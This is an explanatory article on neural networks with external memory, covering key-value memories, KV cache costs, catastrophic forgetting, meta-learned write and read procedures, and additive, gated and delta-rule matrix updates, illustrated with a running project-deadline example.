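# Neural networks that store new information in an external memory without changing their weights

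## What an external memory is, and how it differs from weights and context

A neural network with an external memory can take in new information after training without changing its weights. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the network turns an input into an output. The system stores the new information in a separate set of numbers, the memory, which it changes during use and keeps for later inputs. An early example is *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014), which coupled a network to a memory that it could write to and read from during a computation, much as a computer program uses storage. Most current work concerns large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A company trains such a model once and then deploys it for months to users whose affairs were not in the training data.

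Suppose a user tells a deployed assistant that the Heron project is due on 14 March. Many sessions (unbroken conversations) later, the user asks when Heron is due. Later still, the user says the date has moved to 21 March, and from then on the assistant should give the new date. A person could easily keep track of this with a notepad. A language model fresh from training has no notepad, and the two places where it holds information, its weights and its context, are both rather poorly suited to the job.

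### Weights, context and memory

Training stores general knowledge, such as English grammar or the capital of Peru, in the weights through a very large number of small adjustments. Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Hippocampus*, call this implicit memory and compare it to the neocortex, which consolidates knowledge slowly. They compare a store outside the weights that the model can consult to the hippocampus, which records particular events quickly. The analogy is loose, but it captures the difference in speed that matters for Heron.

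The context is the text the model is processing now: the user's messages, any attached documents, and its own replies so far. A model can use anything in its context immediately, without training. If the user asks about Heron five minutes after mentioning it, the assistant will very probably get the date right. When the session ends, the system ordinarily discards the context and the intermediate numbers computed from it.

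*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares weights, context and external memory. Weights persist across sessions but are hard to update, and the working states that a model computes from its context do not persist. Entries in an external store persist and can be added, changed or deleted. External memory is attractive because it lasts as weights do and can be updated roughly as quickly as context.

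### Writing and reading

Two functions describe all such systems:

new memory = Write(old memory, input)

output = Read(input, memory)

Training sets the parameters of both functions, and after deployment only the memory changes. When the user first mentions Heron, Write takes the current memory and the sentence and returns a memory that contains the date. Other writes follow in later sessions. When the user asks the question, Read computes an answer from the question and the memory at that point. The correction to 21 March is one more call to Write.

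*Learning Random Numbers to Realize Appendable Memory System for Artificial Intelligence* (Yamada, 2024) describes a simple example of an external memory. One network, the Memorizer, receives data and updates a single vector. Another, the Recaller, retrieves the data from that vector. Neither network changes its parameters in the process, so training has to produce a general procedure for storing and recalling data that does not exist at training time, such as the Heron deadline.

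The memory in the two formulas can be a single vector, a matrix, a table of vectors, a text file that a program searches, or a small network whose own parameters change with each write, as in *Metalearned Neural Memory* (2019).

### Keys, values and queries

Many memories store information as pairs of vectors, called associations. Each pair consists of a key, under which the system files an item, and a value, which is the vector it files there. The system looks an item up with another vector, the query. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) compares this arrangement to a book with an index. The index helps a reader find a subject, but its meaning is only in the text on the page. Because keys and values are separate, training can make keys easy to tell apart and values useful once found. The key for the Heron sentence might encode something like "deadline of the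 Heron project" and the value "14 March". The later question should produce a query close to this key, although the wording is different. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, compute each key, value and query by multiplying an input vector by a learned weight matrix.

Attention is the transformer's way of reading from such pairs. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define it as a sum of the values in which the share of each value depends on how well its key matches the query:

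Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of components in a key. The dot product of a query and a key measures how well they match. Dividing by √d keeps these products from becoming too large when the vectors have many components, and the softmax function turns the results into positive shares that add up to one. If the Heron question scores 4 against the Heron key and 1 against the key of another deadline, the shares are about 0.95 and 0.05, so the output is close to the Heron value.

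A transformer performs this operation in every layer for every token it generates, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The system stores them in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache is already a kind of key-value memory, though it ordinarily lasts only as long as one context. It is also a growing memory, meaning that each write adds entries without changing the old ones.

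A fixed-size memory takes up the same space however much the system writes to it. Gershman and colleagues describe one of the earliest, Kohonen's correlation matrix memory, which starts as a matrix M of zeros. To store a value v under a key k, the system adds kᵀv to M. This product is a matrix with one entry for each pairing of a component of k with a component of v. To read from the memory, the system multiplies the query q by M. The result, qM, is the sum of all stored values, each weighted by the dot product of its key with the query, which amounts to attention without the softmax. With the earlier example's scores of 4 and 1, the unrelated deadline now supplies a fifth of the answer, compared with a twentieth when the softmax was used.

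This kind of damage, in which one stored item impairs the recall of another, is called interference, and it is the drawback of a memory that does not grow. A memory that grows needs more storage and more searching. *Metalearned Neural Memory* notes that look-up tables are efficient to write to but may grow without bound if every new item takes a new slot.

### The limits of a long context

An alternative to a separate memory is to put all past sessions back into the context, which is more plausible now than it was a few years ago. Anthropic lists a context window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models at the end of 2026. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that conversations in LoCoMo, a public benchmark of questions about very long conversations, average about 16,000 tokens over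 up to 32 sessions. The version that *AMA* (2026) uses has ten conversations and 1,540 questions. The window could hold about sixty conversations of average length, so a good score on LoCoMo does not necessarily show that a system can hold more than a context can.

Long contexts are expensive, however, and the expense is easy to calculate. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size of the cache in bytes as

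2 × layers × key-value heads × components per head × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys and values, and a head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer. Meta's Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads in each and 128 components per head, and at two bytes per number this makes 327,680 bytes per token. A context of 128,000 tokens then takes 42 GB and one of a million tokens 328 GB, more than the combined memory of four Nvidia H100 accelerators. The sentence "The Heron project is due on 14 March" has 36 characters and perhaps ten tokens, so it would occupy over 3 MB. Some architectures store much less per token (Singh finds a twelvefold spread across six models) but in all of them the cache grows linearly with the length of the context.

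Long contexts also slow generation, because the model must read the whole cache for every new token. *VeriCache* (2026) puts one generation step of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model at about 5 milliseconds with 5,000 tokens of context and about 25 milliseconds with 500,000. Serving many users at once multiplies the storage, since each has a separate cache. *MosaicKV* (2026) calculates that a model of that size needs a terabyte of cache for eight simultaneous requests of a million tokens each, or 64 times the size of its weights.

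Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens but only $0.20 per million for cache reads, which reuse the stored keys and values of text the model has already processed. Reloading a full window therefore costs a fortieth as much as processing it again, so the cost argument against keeping a history in context is much weaker when that history stays the same from one request to the next. However, a cache that a provider saves and reloads in a later session is no longer just context. It is a growing memory in the sense above, and it takes up a lot of storage.

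A context window is also finite, so when it fills up, some text has to be dropped, possibly the sentence about Heron. Adding a correction to the context doesn't replace the old date. Both dates remain, and the model has to work out each time it reads them that the later one is correct.

### The trouble with updating weights in use

The other way to do without a separate memory is to keep training the model after deployment. Each new fact then requires more computation, and a service with many users would need either separate weights for each user or shared weights that mix everyone's private information. Low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable matrices that modify a large model, greatly reduce the resources needed for separate versions, so resource demands alone would probably not rule out this approach.

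Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or facts when training on new data changes a network's weights, is the more serious obstacle. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured it in a situation quite like that of the Heron assistant. They invented facts, for instance about a metal that melts when cooled, and wrote twenty of them one at a time into Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. For each fact they trained a new adapter and merged it into the weights. Then they asked about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when they had trained each fact by repeating a single statement of it, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples per fact, such as paraphrases, question-answer pairs and consequences. A second set of facts gave 2.9% and 36.8%.

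Whether a fact survived depended mainly on how the researchers wrote the facts that came after it, and little on how they wrote the fact itself. In a separate test with ten later facts, writing the later facts as varied examples instead of repeated statements raised retention of the original fact by 37.6 percentage points. Making the same change to the original fact made no clear difference. Writing the Heron deadline as varied examples would therefore do little to protect it if whatever the user says next is written as repeated statements.

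Other abilities declined too, even with varied examples. The average score on a small test of mathematics, general knowledge and format-following fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Accuracy at applying new facts placed directly in the prompt fell from 83.3% to 73.9%, so writing to the weights had also damaged the model's use of context. These numbers may overstate the problem for a project deadline, because most of the invented facts contradicted what the model had already learned, and a deadline would not. O'Neill and colleagues also did not control for the size of the weight changes, which were larger for the repeated statements.

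Better training methods can reduce forgetting. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, studied models that train further on a new body of text, and traced much of the forgetting to the output embeddings of tokens that are rare in that text. An output embedding is the vector a model uses to score a token as the possible next one. A one-line change to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in the seven configurations where training was stable. Repairing the affected embeddings after training recovered less than 5%, so they need to be protected during training.

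That last result is also relevant to another difficulty, that weight updates cannot be undone cleanly. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts for which the model now failed every question, and found that a median of 69% of the original gain in the log-probability of the fact's statement remained. Most of the wrong answers contained material from a fact written later. The old information seems to have stayed in the weights, at least in part, while the questions elicited something else. Gershman and colleagues review a theorem consistent with this: a linear layer trained by gradient descent gives exactly the same outputs as a key-value memory that has stored every training input together with its error signal, so no input is ever erased, although retrieval may fail. A language model is much more complex than a single linear layer, and O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the lost facts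 are recoverable. Still, removing the 14 March deadline would require finding its trace among weights that many later updates have also changed. Restoring a saved copy of the earlier weights would work, but it would also remove everything learned since.

### Four demands

To handle the Heron deadline properly, a memory must store the date after one exposure, because the user mentions it once. It must find the date even when the wording changes, since the user said "due" and later asks when the project must be "finished". It must replace 14 March with 21 March and not return the old date, even when a question resembles the original sentence more than the correction. It must do all this without changing the rest of its contents or the model's general abilities.

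Meeting any one of these demands is not hard, but they conflict. Keys that match every possible paraphrase of the Heron question are likely to match questions about other projects too. A growing memory makes it very easy to store a fact after one exposure, but it then holds two Heron dates, and the system needs a way to choose between them. Huang and colleagues rate the risk of forgetting in external memory as negligible because entries stay the same until someone modifies them. This is fair for stores that keep their entries separate. In a fixed-size matrix, however, every write changes numbers that other associations also depend on, so it is difficult to replace one date without disturbing the rest.

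## Training a network to store and recall data it has never seen

A network learns a general procedure for storing and recalling facts such as the Heron deadline by practising on made-up items. The training program discards these items afterwards, but the procedure remains in the weights, and the network later applies it to facts that users supply.

### One training episode

Training consists of a great many short exercises, or episodes. In each one, the program makes up some items, has the network write them to an empty memory, takes them away and asks about one of them:

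```
repeat for many episodes:
    memory = empty
    items = several new random pairs of a name and a value

    for each (name, value) in items:
        memory = Write(memory, name, value)

    hide the items
    pick one (name, value) from items
    answer = Read(memory, name)
    error = difference between answer and value

    send the gradient of the error back through Read,
        through the memory, and through every Write
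    adjust the weights of Read and Write
    discard the memory
```

The program has to hide the items during recall, since a network that still had them as input would answer correctly without writing anything to memory. *GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026) calls this context removal. In the paper's main test, the network must produce a value from only its name and the memory. Each name and each value is two characters long, drawn from an alphabet of 62.

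The gradient contains one number for each weight, which is the rate and direction in which the error would change if that weight increased slightly. Backpropagation computes these numbers by working backwards from the error through every step of the calculation. Those steps include the writes to memory, so training can use a wrong answer at the end of an episode to adjust how the network writes items at the beginning.

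### How an error in reading corrects the writing

Kohonen's matrix memory is simple enough to follow this by hand. It adds kᵀv to a matrix M for each item and answers a query q with qM. Suppose that Write has stored two items with keys k₁ and k₂ and values v₁ and v₂, that all these vectors and the query have length 1, and that the two values are perpendicular. The query for the first item matches its own key perfectly (q·k₁ = 1) but also overlaps a little with the other key (q·k₂ = 0.25). The answer is then

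qM = (q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ = v₁ + 0.25v₂

The correct answer is v₁, which leaves an error vector δ = 0.25v₂. If the program measures the error E as half the squared length of δ, its gradient with respect to each key is

∂E/∂kᵢ = (δ·vᵢ)q

For the first key this is zero, because δ is perpendicular to v₁. For the second it is 0.25q, so a training step of size η would change k₂ to k₂ − 0.25ηq and reduce the overlap from 0.25 to 0.25(1 − η). In practice, training adjusts the weights that Write uses to compute the keys, because the keys are discarded when the episode ends. Over many episodes, Write learns to give different items keys that overlap very little, although the training never specifies what the keys should be.

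An experiment by Kuratov and colleagues indicates how much recall depends on this path. Their memory consists of eight vectors placed before the model's ordinary input. To write, the system adjusts these vectors by one or more steps of gradient descent so that the model can better reproduce the text from them. Training therefore has to compute the gradient of a gradient. With one writing step per episode, the network recalled 99.7% of values from sets of eight pairs and 96.3% from sets of sixteen. When they left out the second-order part of the training gradient, which indicates how the writing steps themselves should change, accuracy fell to 12.9% for eight pairs and 3.0% for sixteen, even though the system still adjusted its memory by gradient descent in every episode.

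The question at the end of the episode also affects what the network stores. This system's writing steps treat names and values alike, but the trained network learned to store values more accurately. This makes sense, because the query supplies the name.

*Metalearned Neural Memory* adds a second training error, the difference between each value and what the memory returns for its key immediately after the write. The write operation is then trained on every item, not just the one in the final question. Training the memory's starting contents as well led to severe overfitting, so each episode begins from the same fixed random numbers. Kuratov and colleagues did train the starting contents, apparently without this problem.

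Backpropagation through writes uses a lot of accelerator memory, because the program must keep the intermediate results of every write until the question comes. For a text of 1,024 tokens, a backward pass in the system of Kuratov and colleagues at first took about one second and 60 GB. A more efficient implementation reduced this to about 0.6 seconds and 30 GB. Training episodes are therefore very short compared with months of use, and a deployed Write will have to handle many more items than it did in training.

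### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

An episode teaches a network to use its memory only if the answer cannot come from anywhere else. Suppose the developers practise with three projects and three dates, and either keep the same pairs throughout training or deal the dates out afresh in each episode:

| Training data | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Best accuracy without a memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | Heron 14 March, Kestrel 2 April, Plover 9 May | Heron 14 March, Kestrel 2 April, Plover 9 May | 100% |
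| Fresh pairs | Heron 2 April, Kestrel 9 May, Plover 14 March | Heron 9 May, Kestrel 14 March, Plover 2 April | 33% |

When the pairs are fixed, Read can learn the three dates in its weights and answer without using the memory. The error then falls to zero, the gradient vanishes, and Write stops learning, whatever it stores. After training, if a user says that Heron is due on 21 March, the system still answers 14 March. When training uses fresh pairs, the weights can hold only the list of possible dates. A network that doesn't use its memory is then right a third of the time, and it can only do better by using information from the memory.

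*Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) trained a small language model with no external memory on a fixed set of inputs paired with random outputs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the model reproduced 87.8% of the outputs, but its accuracy on inputs outside the training set did not increase. With enough repetition, a network can store arbitrary pairs in its weights, but this does not teach it to handle new ones.

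*A Systematic Review of Few-Shot Learning in Medical Imaging* (2023) describes how Santoro and colleagues, in work published in 2016, trained a network with an external memory to classify inputs. They gave it each label one step after the input and shuffled the labels in every episode. *Meta-Learning via Feature-Label Memory Network* (2017) used a similar set-up and explains that the shuffling keeps the model from slowly learning in its weights which label goes with which input.

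Shuffling alone does not guarantee a general skill. Three projects and three dates can be paired in only six ways, so Write could learn a code for each arrangement and fail when a fourth project appears. There must be far too many possible episodes for the network to learn them one by one. One task in *Metalearned Neural Memory* splits the 26 letters of the alphabet at random into two halves and pairs each letter in one half with a letter in the other to make a toy dictionary. About 6.5 × 10¹⁶ such dictionaries are possible. The network sees some words with their translations and must then translate a new word made of the same letters. The network reached zero error on the two hardest versions of the task, while two comparison networks, one of which used a look-up table as its memory, failed to converge.

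Even with good data, a network may underuse its external memory. *Partially Non-Recurrent Controllers for Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2018) points out that the network operating the memory often has a small internal memory of its own. The network can sometimes solve the training task with this internal memory.

A direct way to test whether a network recalls data from its memory is to erase the memory just before the question. Larson (2026) did this in *Constant-Memory Recall*, using a small network with two matrix memories, trained on episodes of 32 pairings that were all redrawn every time. The network chose the right value out of the 32 in 99.95% of cases. When Larson set the first matrix to zero after the network had written the pairings, accuracy in the three training runs fell to between 0.02% and 3.4%, where guessing would give 3.1%. Erasing the second matrix made almost no difference.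 The network's weights, about 14 million of them, contain the procedure for storing pairings, and its memory of 8,192 numbers contains the pairings of the current episode.

Fresh random data are not sufficient either. Larson trained a network with a vector memory and an ordinary transformer on the same episodes, and neither did better than guessing. The vector memory's failure isn't very surprising, because it was 64 times smaller than the matrices and used a simpler kind of write. The transformer's failure is harder to explain, since it could attend to all the pairings and Larson tried eleven configurations of model size, learning rate and training length. Kuratov and colleagues trained a small transformer to recall 32 random pairs with 99.8% accuracy, so the architecture can learn this kind of task. Some detail of Larson's set-up or training procedure probably caused the failure.

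### Appendable Memory and Neural Turing Machines

The Appendable Memory system, which Yamada presented in July 2024, is the simplest form of this design. The Memorizer serves as Write, the Recaller serves as Read, and the memory is a single vector. Networks ordinarily learn the features of their training data, but Yamada wanted these to learn two operations, memorizing and recalling. Yamada therefore randomized all the training data so that there would be no features to learn. The operations should then work on any data, including what users supply after deployment.

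Yamada also claims that current machine learning methods, by which Yamada means merely repeating input and output sequences, cannot produce such a system. The Neural Turing Machine, from ten years earlier, is a good test of this claim because Graves and colleagues trained it by ordinary gradient descent on inputs and correct outputs.

A Neural Turing Machine consists of a network, the controller, and a memory matrix, which in these experiments had 128 rows, or locations, of 20 numbers each. At each step the controller produces a weighting w, a set of shares that add up to one across the locations. Reading returns the weighted sum of the rows:

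r = Σᵢ w(i) M(i)

Writing first erases and then adds:

M(i) ← M(i) × (1 − w(i)e) + w(i)a

Here e is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that determines how much of each component to erase, a is the vector to add, and multiplication is componentwise. The Neural Turing Machine can spread each operation over several locations, so a small change in the weighting makes a small change in the error, and backpropagation can pass through the memory. An ordinary computer's all-or-nothing choice of whether to write to a location has no useful gradient. The controller can set the weighting by comparing a key with the contents of each location, or by moving on from the location it used last.

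Graves and colleagues first trained the network to copy sequences of one to twenty random eight-bit vectors. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible sequences of twenty vectors, and the version with the simpler controller had only about 17,000 weights, so it could not have learned the sequences individually. It had evidently learned a procedure, because it also copied sequences of 50 with very few mistakes. On a sequence of 120, it duplicated one vector, which shifted all the later ones by a step. The researchers concluded from the pattern of reads and writes that the network put each vector in the next free location, then returned to the start and read them in order.

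A second task was closer to the Heron problem. Each item consisted of 18 random bits. The network received two to six items, then one of them again, and had to produce the item that had followed it. The Neural Turing Machine reached almost zero error within about 30,000 episodes. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network that has only its internal state as memory, had not reached zero error after a million. With the simpler controller, the Neural Turing Machine was also nearly perfect on lists of twelve items, twice as long as the longest lists it was trained on.

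Yamada's claim is therefore correct for a fixed set of inputs and outputs, for the reason the three projects illustrate, but wrong about training on inputs and outputs in general. In 2014, Graves and colleagues trained their network this way, without telling it what to write, and it learned to store and recall data. Using random data made this possible. Their LSTM also copied random sequences of up to twenty vectors almost perfectly, so keeping random data in a network's internal state was not new in 2024 either.

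Unlike the Neural Turing Machine, Yamada's design separates the writing network from the reading network and uses a single vector without locations. Yamada also wants the vector to keep accumulating knowledge after deployment, whereas Graves and colleagues reset the memory at the start of every sequence. Finally, Yamada states as a general principle what earlier work had treated as part of the experimental set-up.

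The training data probably does not have to be random, though, as long as good answers depend on what the network has written to memory. Kuratov and colleagues also trained their system on Wikipedia passages, which are full of regularities. GPT-2, a small language model, wrote the first 128 tokens of a passage into 32 memory vectors and then predicted the next 128 without seeing the first half. Its average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, was 2.92, compared with 3.20 with no access to the first half and 2.72 with the first half in its context. The memory therefore provided somewhat more than half of the possible benefit. The network learned to write without random data, presumably because the first half of a passage contains names and details that the weights alone cannot predict.

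### From random items to language

Random pairs are much simpler than conversation because they are independent of one another and equally important, and the query repeats the stored name exactly. A user may mention the Heron deadline between remarks about the Heron budget and another project's deadline, and most of the surrounding text is not worth storing. The user may also word the question differently from the original sentence. A network can be excellent at recalling random pairs without having been trained to handle these difficulties.

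A method that does better on random pairs can do worse on language. Kuratov and colleagues compared their system with the Recurrent Memory Transformer, which has a memory of the same size but writes to it in an ordinary forward pass. On sixteen random pairs, their system recalled 96.3% with one writing step and the Recurrent Memory Transformer recalled 45.5%. On questions about single sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, their system scored 38.1% and the Recurrent Memory Transformer 42.6%. Five writing steps raised their system's score to 54.9%, so gradient-based writing does work on language. But for these language tests, they started with pretrained language models and trained them on each task separately. Their results are evidence that the training method carries over to language, but they don't show whether a network that learned to store random pairs could also store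 language.

Rewording is a serious problem even for models trained on ordinary text. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, also found that such training leaves recall underdeveloped. They replaced the answer in a document with a different one and tested whether small language models would give the replacement. A standard transformer did so in 16.4% of cases when asked the original question, and in 73.8% when prompted with the four words just before the answer in the document. For a model with a fixed-size memory, the figures were 14.4% and 60.3%. In many cases the models could recall the new answer, but the question did not elicit it. Some of this may be due to small models' poor understanding of questions, which a larger model would not share. Wu (2026), in *Delta N-gram*, trained a writer to store facts for question answering and found a similar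 weakness. When the question was paraphrased, the writer's memory was no more useful than an empty one.

Extra training on recall helps a model retrieve new information, but the gain depends on the prompt. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a fixed-size-memory model on text in which some sentences appeared twice, and gave more weight to predictions that benefited from distant context. They then tested it on finding numbers, codes and words hidden in long texts. Accuracy rose from 37.2% to 54.4% with a standard question, and from 53.1% to 83.8% with a prompt that repeated the exact words that came before the answer in the text. The model improved most when the prompt had the same form as the repetition in its training text.

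Developers could build these difficulties into the episodes by keeping the sentences natural and randomising only the facts in them. For example, they could give Heron a new date in every episode and ask for it in many different ways. The experiments with shuffled labels worked roughly like this. The network could learn in its weights what the inputs of a class have in common, and needed its memory only for the labels. Such training would still cover only the kinds of fact and question that the developers had thought of.

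A network also has to be trained to replace stored values. Each of Larson's episodes gives one value to each of 32 different names, so the network never has to replace an old value. Graves and colleagues included a task in which the memory had to keep changing. They generated each 200-bit sequence from a new random table of probabilities, and the network had to predict every bit from the previous five. Its predictions were close to the best possible, and it seems to have made them by keeping counts in its memory and updating them as it went. The same architecture had learned to fill successive locations when the task was copying, so the way a network learns to write depends on what its episodes require. To learn to replace 14 March with 21 March, it would need episodes that give a project one date and then another, and require the network to recall the current one.

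## Writing into a memory of fixed size

Whether a memory can replace a stored date of 14 March with 21 March depends on both its training and the formula it uses to write. A matrix is the simplest memory for working through this formula with actual numbers, and some of the newest memories for large language models are still matrices.

### The additive write

Start with a matrix S of zeros and treat keys, values and queries as columns of numbers. The additive write and the read are then

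S ← S + v kᵀ

output = S q

This is Kohonen's memory, with S as the transpose of the earlier matrix M. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) traces such memories to 1972 papers by Anderson and by Kohonen, and calls the write Hebbian. The term comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active. Similarly, an entry of S grows when the corresponding components of the key and the value are both large.

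Suppose that the Heron deadline has the key k₁ = (1, 0) and the value v₁ = (3, 1), and that the deadline of another project, Kestrel, has the key k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the value v₂ = (0, 2). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product, or overlap, is 0.6. The two additive writes produce these matrices:

```
after Heron        after Kestrel
3     0            3      0
1     0            2.2    1.6
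```

Reading k₁ now gives (3, 2.2) instead of (3, 1), because the result includes 0.6 times the Kestrel value. Reading k₂ gives (1.8, 2.6), which includes 0.6 times the Heron value. Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Triadic Linear Attention* that a read is exact only if the query is perpendicular to the keys of all the other items.

Corrections are a bigger problem. Suppose the user changes the Heron deadline before mentioning Kestrel, and the new value is (5, 1). After an additive write under k₁, the memory returns (8, 2), the sum of the old and new values, which might correspond to a third date. Writing the difference, (2, 0), would have given the right answer, but the system would first have to read what the memory already returns for k₁.

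### The forget gate

One way to make room for new values is to shrink the old contents before each write:

S ← λS + v kᵀ

The forget gate λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of its old contents that the memory keeps. With λ = 0.5, the corrected Heron key returns (6.5, 1.5), which is closer to the correct (5, 1) but still wrong. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) compares ten write rules for matrix memories, several of which differ mainly in this gate. RetNet uses one constant λ, Mamba2 computes λ from the current input, and Gated Linear Attention computes a separate λ for each row of the matrix.

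*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that this kind of forgetting affects the whole state. Every write therefore weakens the Heron deadline. With λ = 0.99, an association keeps 37% of its strength after a hundred writes and 0.004% after a thousand, so a system that writes at every token would lose the date within a page or two of conversation. For the date to last for weeks, a gate that computes λ from the input must keep it extremely close to 1 for almost every token.

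### The delta rule

The delta rule first reads what the memory returns for the new key and then writes only the difference between that and the wanted value:

S ← S + β(v − S k)kᵀ

Here β is the write strength. If the key has length 1, reading with that key immediately after the write returns (1 − β) times the old value plus β times the new value. With β = 1, the new value replaces the old one exactly.

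The rule is one step of gradient descent on the squared recall error,

L = ½‖v − S k‖²

The error vector is e = v − S k. The entry of S in row i and column j affects only component i of S k, in proportion to kⱼ, so the derivative of L with respect to that entry is −eᵢkⱼ. The gradient for the whole matrix is then −e kᵀ. A step of size β against the gradient adds βe kᵀ to S, which is the delta rule. Irie and Gershman show that the additive write is also a gradient step, but on −vᵀS k. This quantity keeps falling as S grows, so the additive update doesn't shrink when an item is already stored, and writing the same pair twice doubles the answer.

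Widrow and Hoff introduced the delta rule in 1960 to train networks. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, replaced the additive write of a transformer without softmax with the delta rule, and had the network compute β for each input. Irie and Gershman report that the resulting model, DeltaNet, has since consistently done better than the additive version in language modelling, game playing and several other areas.

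In the example, the memory holds only the Heron deadline when the user mentions Kestrel. Because the keys overlap, reading k₂ already gives (1.8, 0.6). Subtracting this from the desired value (0, 2) gives (−1.8, 1.4), which the delta rule writes under k₂. Reading k₂ then gives exactly (0, 2), but the result of reading k₁ also changes by 0.6 × (−1.8, 1.4), to (1.92, 1.84).

| Written after the first Heron value | Key read | Wanted | Additive write | Delta rule, β = 1 |
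|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel, (0, 2) under k₂ | k₂ | (0, 2) | (1.8, 2.6) | (0, 2) |
| Kestrel, (0, 2) under k₂ | k₁ | (3, 1) | (3, 2.2) | (1.92, 1.84) |
| New Heron date, (5, 1) under k₁ | k₁ | (5, 1) | (8, 2) | (5, 1) |

The delta rule can therefore fully replace an item's old value, but it still disturbs other items with overlapping keys. In this example it disturbs the Heron deadline slightly more than the additive write does (the error has length 1.37 instead of 1.2), although the total error over both items is much smaller. The old value is fully replaced only if the correction has the same key as the original. If the user words the correction differently and the two keys overlap by only 0.6, the original key then returns 0.64 times the old value plus 0.6 times the new one.

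The matrix is large enough to hold both deadlines. With rows (3, −2.25) and (1, 1.75), it would return both values exactly. The delta rule misses this solution because each write accounts only for the current pair. Writing the two pairs alternately would approach it, since each write in this example leaves an error 0.6 times as large as the one before. But the user mentions each deadline only once. Some designs compute a better matrix directly. MesaNet, for example, solves for the matrix that best fits the stored pairs, which takes an iterative calculation at each step. *Kalman Linear Attention* (Shaj, Barker and colleagues, 2026) avoids the iteration. Its memory includes an estimate of its own uncertainty, and a new item changes the contents more where the uncertainty is large.

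Another remedy is to reduce the overlap. Sieberling and colleagues store each value under two keys at once, so the overlap between two entries is the product of the overlaps between their first keys and between their second keys. If both of these are 0.6, retrieving one value brings in only 0.36 of the other. This requires a larger state. In a model of about 400 million parameters, quadrupling the state this way raised average accuracy on six recall tasks from 26.2% to 31.1%, while other ways of quadrupling it reached 28.5% at most.

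### Combining the gate and the delta rule

A memory that only corrects what is stored under the current key cannot quickly clear out old material, and a memory that only decays cannot replace one particular item. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) tested both kinds on finding a single item hidden in a long text, and neither was clearly better. When the item was a number in a text of 2,000 tokens, Mamba2, which has a forget gate but no delta rule, found it in 98.4% of cases, and DeltaNet, which has the delta rule but no gate, found it in 47.2%. At 16,000 tokens, Mamba2 found the number in 0.0% of cases and DeltaNet in 5.4%. When the item was a pass key in a text of 16,000 tokens, DeltaNet found it in 71.4% of cases and Mamba2 in 5.4%.

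*Gated Delta Networks* (2024) combines them. The memory shrinks by λ, and the delta rule then corrects what remains:

S ← λS + β(v − λS k)kᵀ

This model has done better than DeltaNet in language modelling, but Irie and Gershman recommend trying both on other tasks, because decay hurt performance in some games in their unpublished experiments. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) uses separate strengths for removing the old value and adding the new one, where earlier versions used a single β for both. The removal strength varies across the components of the key and the addition strength across those of the value, according to *Gated Slot Attention-2* (2026).

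### δ-mem

All these models have a matrix memory built in from the start of training. Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *δ-mem*, instead attached one to finished language models whose weights they froze, mainly Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The main version does the following in each layer, where x is the model's internal vector for the current token:

```
q = normalise(tanh(Wq x))
k = normalise(tanh(Wk x))
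v = Wv x
β = sigmoid(Wβ x + b)
λ = 1 − β

r = S q                              read the old state
query  = backbone query + 2 A r      correct the query
output = attention(query) + 2 B r    correct the output
S = λS + β(v − S k)kᵀ                write to the state
```

The vectors q, k, v and r have eight components each, so S is an 8×8 matrix. The gates β and λ also have eight components, one for each row of S, so one row can keep its contents while another stores new information. The network reads the memory before updating it, so what it writes for the current token can be read only at later tokens.

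A and B are trained matrices that turn the eight numbers in r into corrections to the backbone's attention. These corrections are called low-rank because they can vary in only eight directions per layer, however long the vectors they modify. An ordinary LoRA adapter is also low-rank, but it modifies the model in the same way whatever the user has said before. In δ-mem, the corrections change with the contents of S because r depends on S, even though A and B stay fixed after training.

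Correcting the query changes which tokens of the current context receive attention, while correcting the output adds information directly. If the Heron date is no longer in the context, only the output correction can supply it. In tests on two benchmarks with the history still in context, the average score rose from 41.6 to 44.5 with the query correction alone, to 47.1 with the output correction alone, and to 48.0 with both.

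δ-mem's memory is much smaller than the model's KV cache. Across the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, the memory matrices contain 2,304 numbers in total, while the KV cache, with 8 key-value heads of 128 components in each layer, takes 73,728 numbers for a single token. The trained part of δ-mem has 4.87 million parameters, 0.12% as many as the backbone.

Coupling the gates through λ = 1 − β has a drawback. Unlike the gated delta rule above, this write subtracts the full old answer from a state that has already shrunk. If all rows use the same β, reading k straight after the write gives

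(1 − 2β) S k + βv

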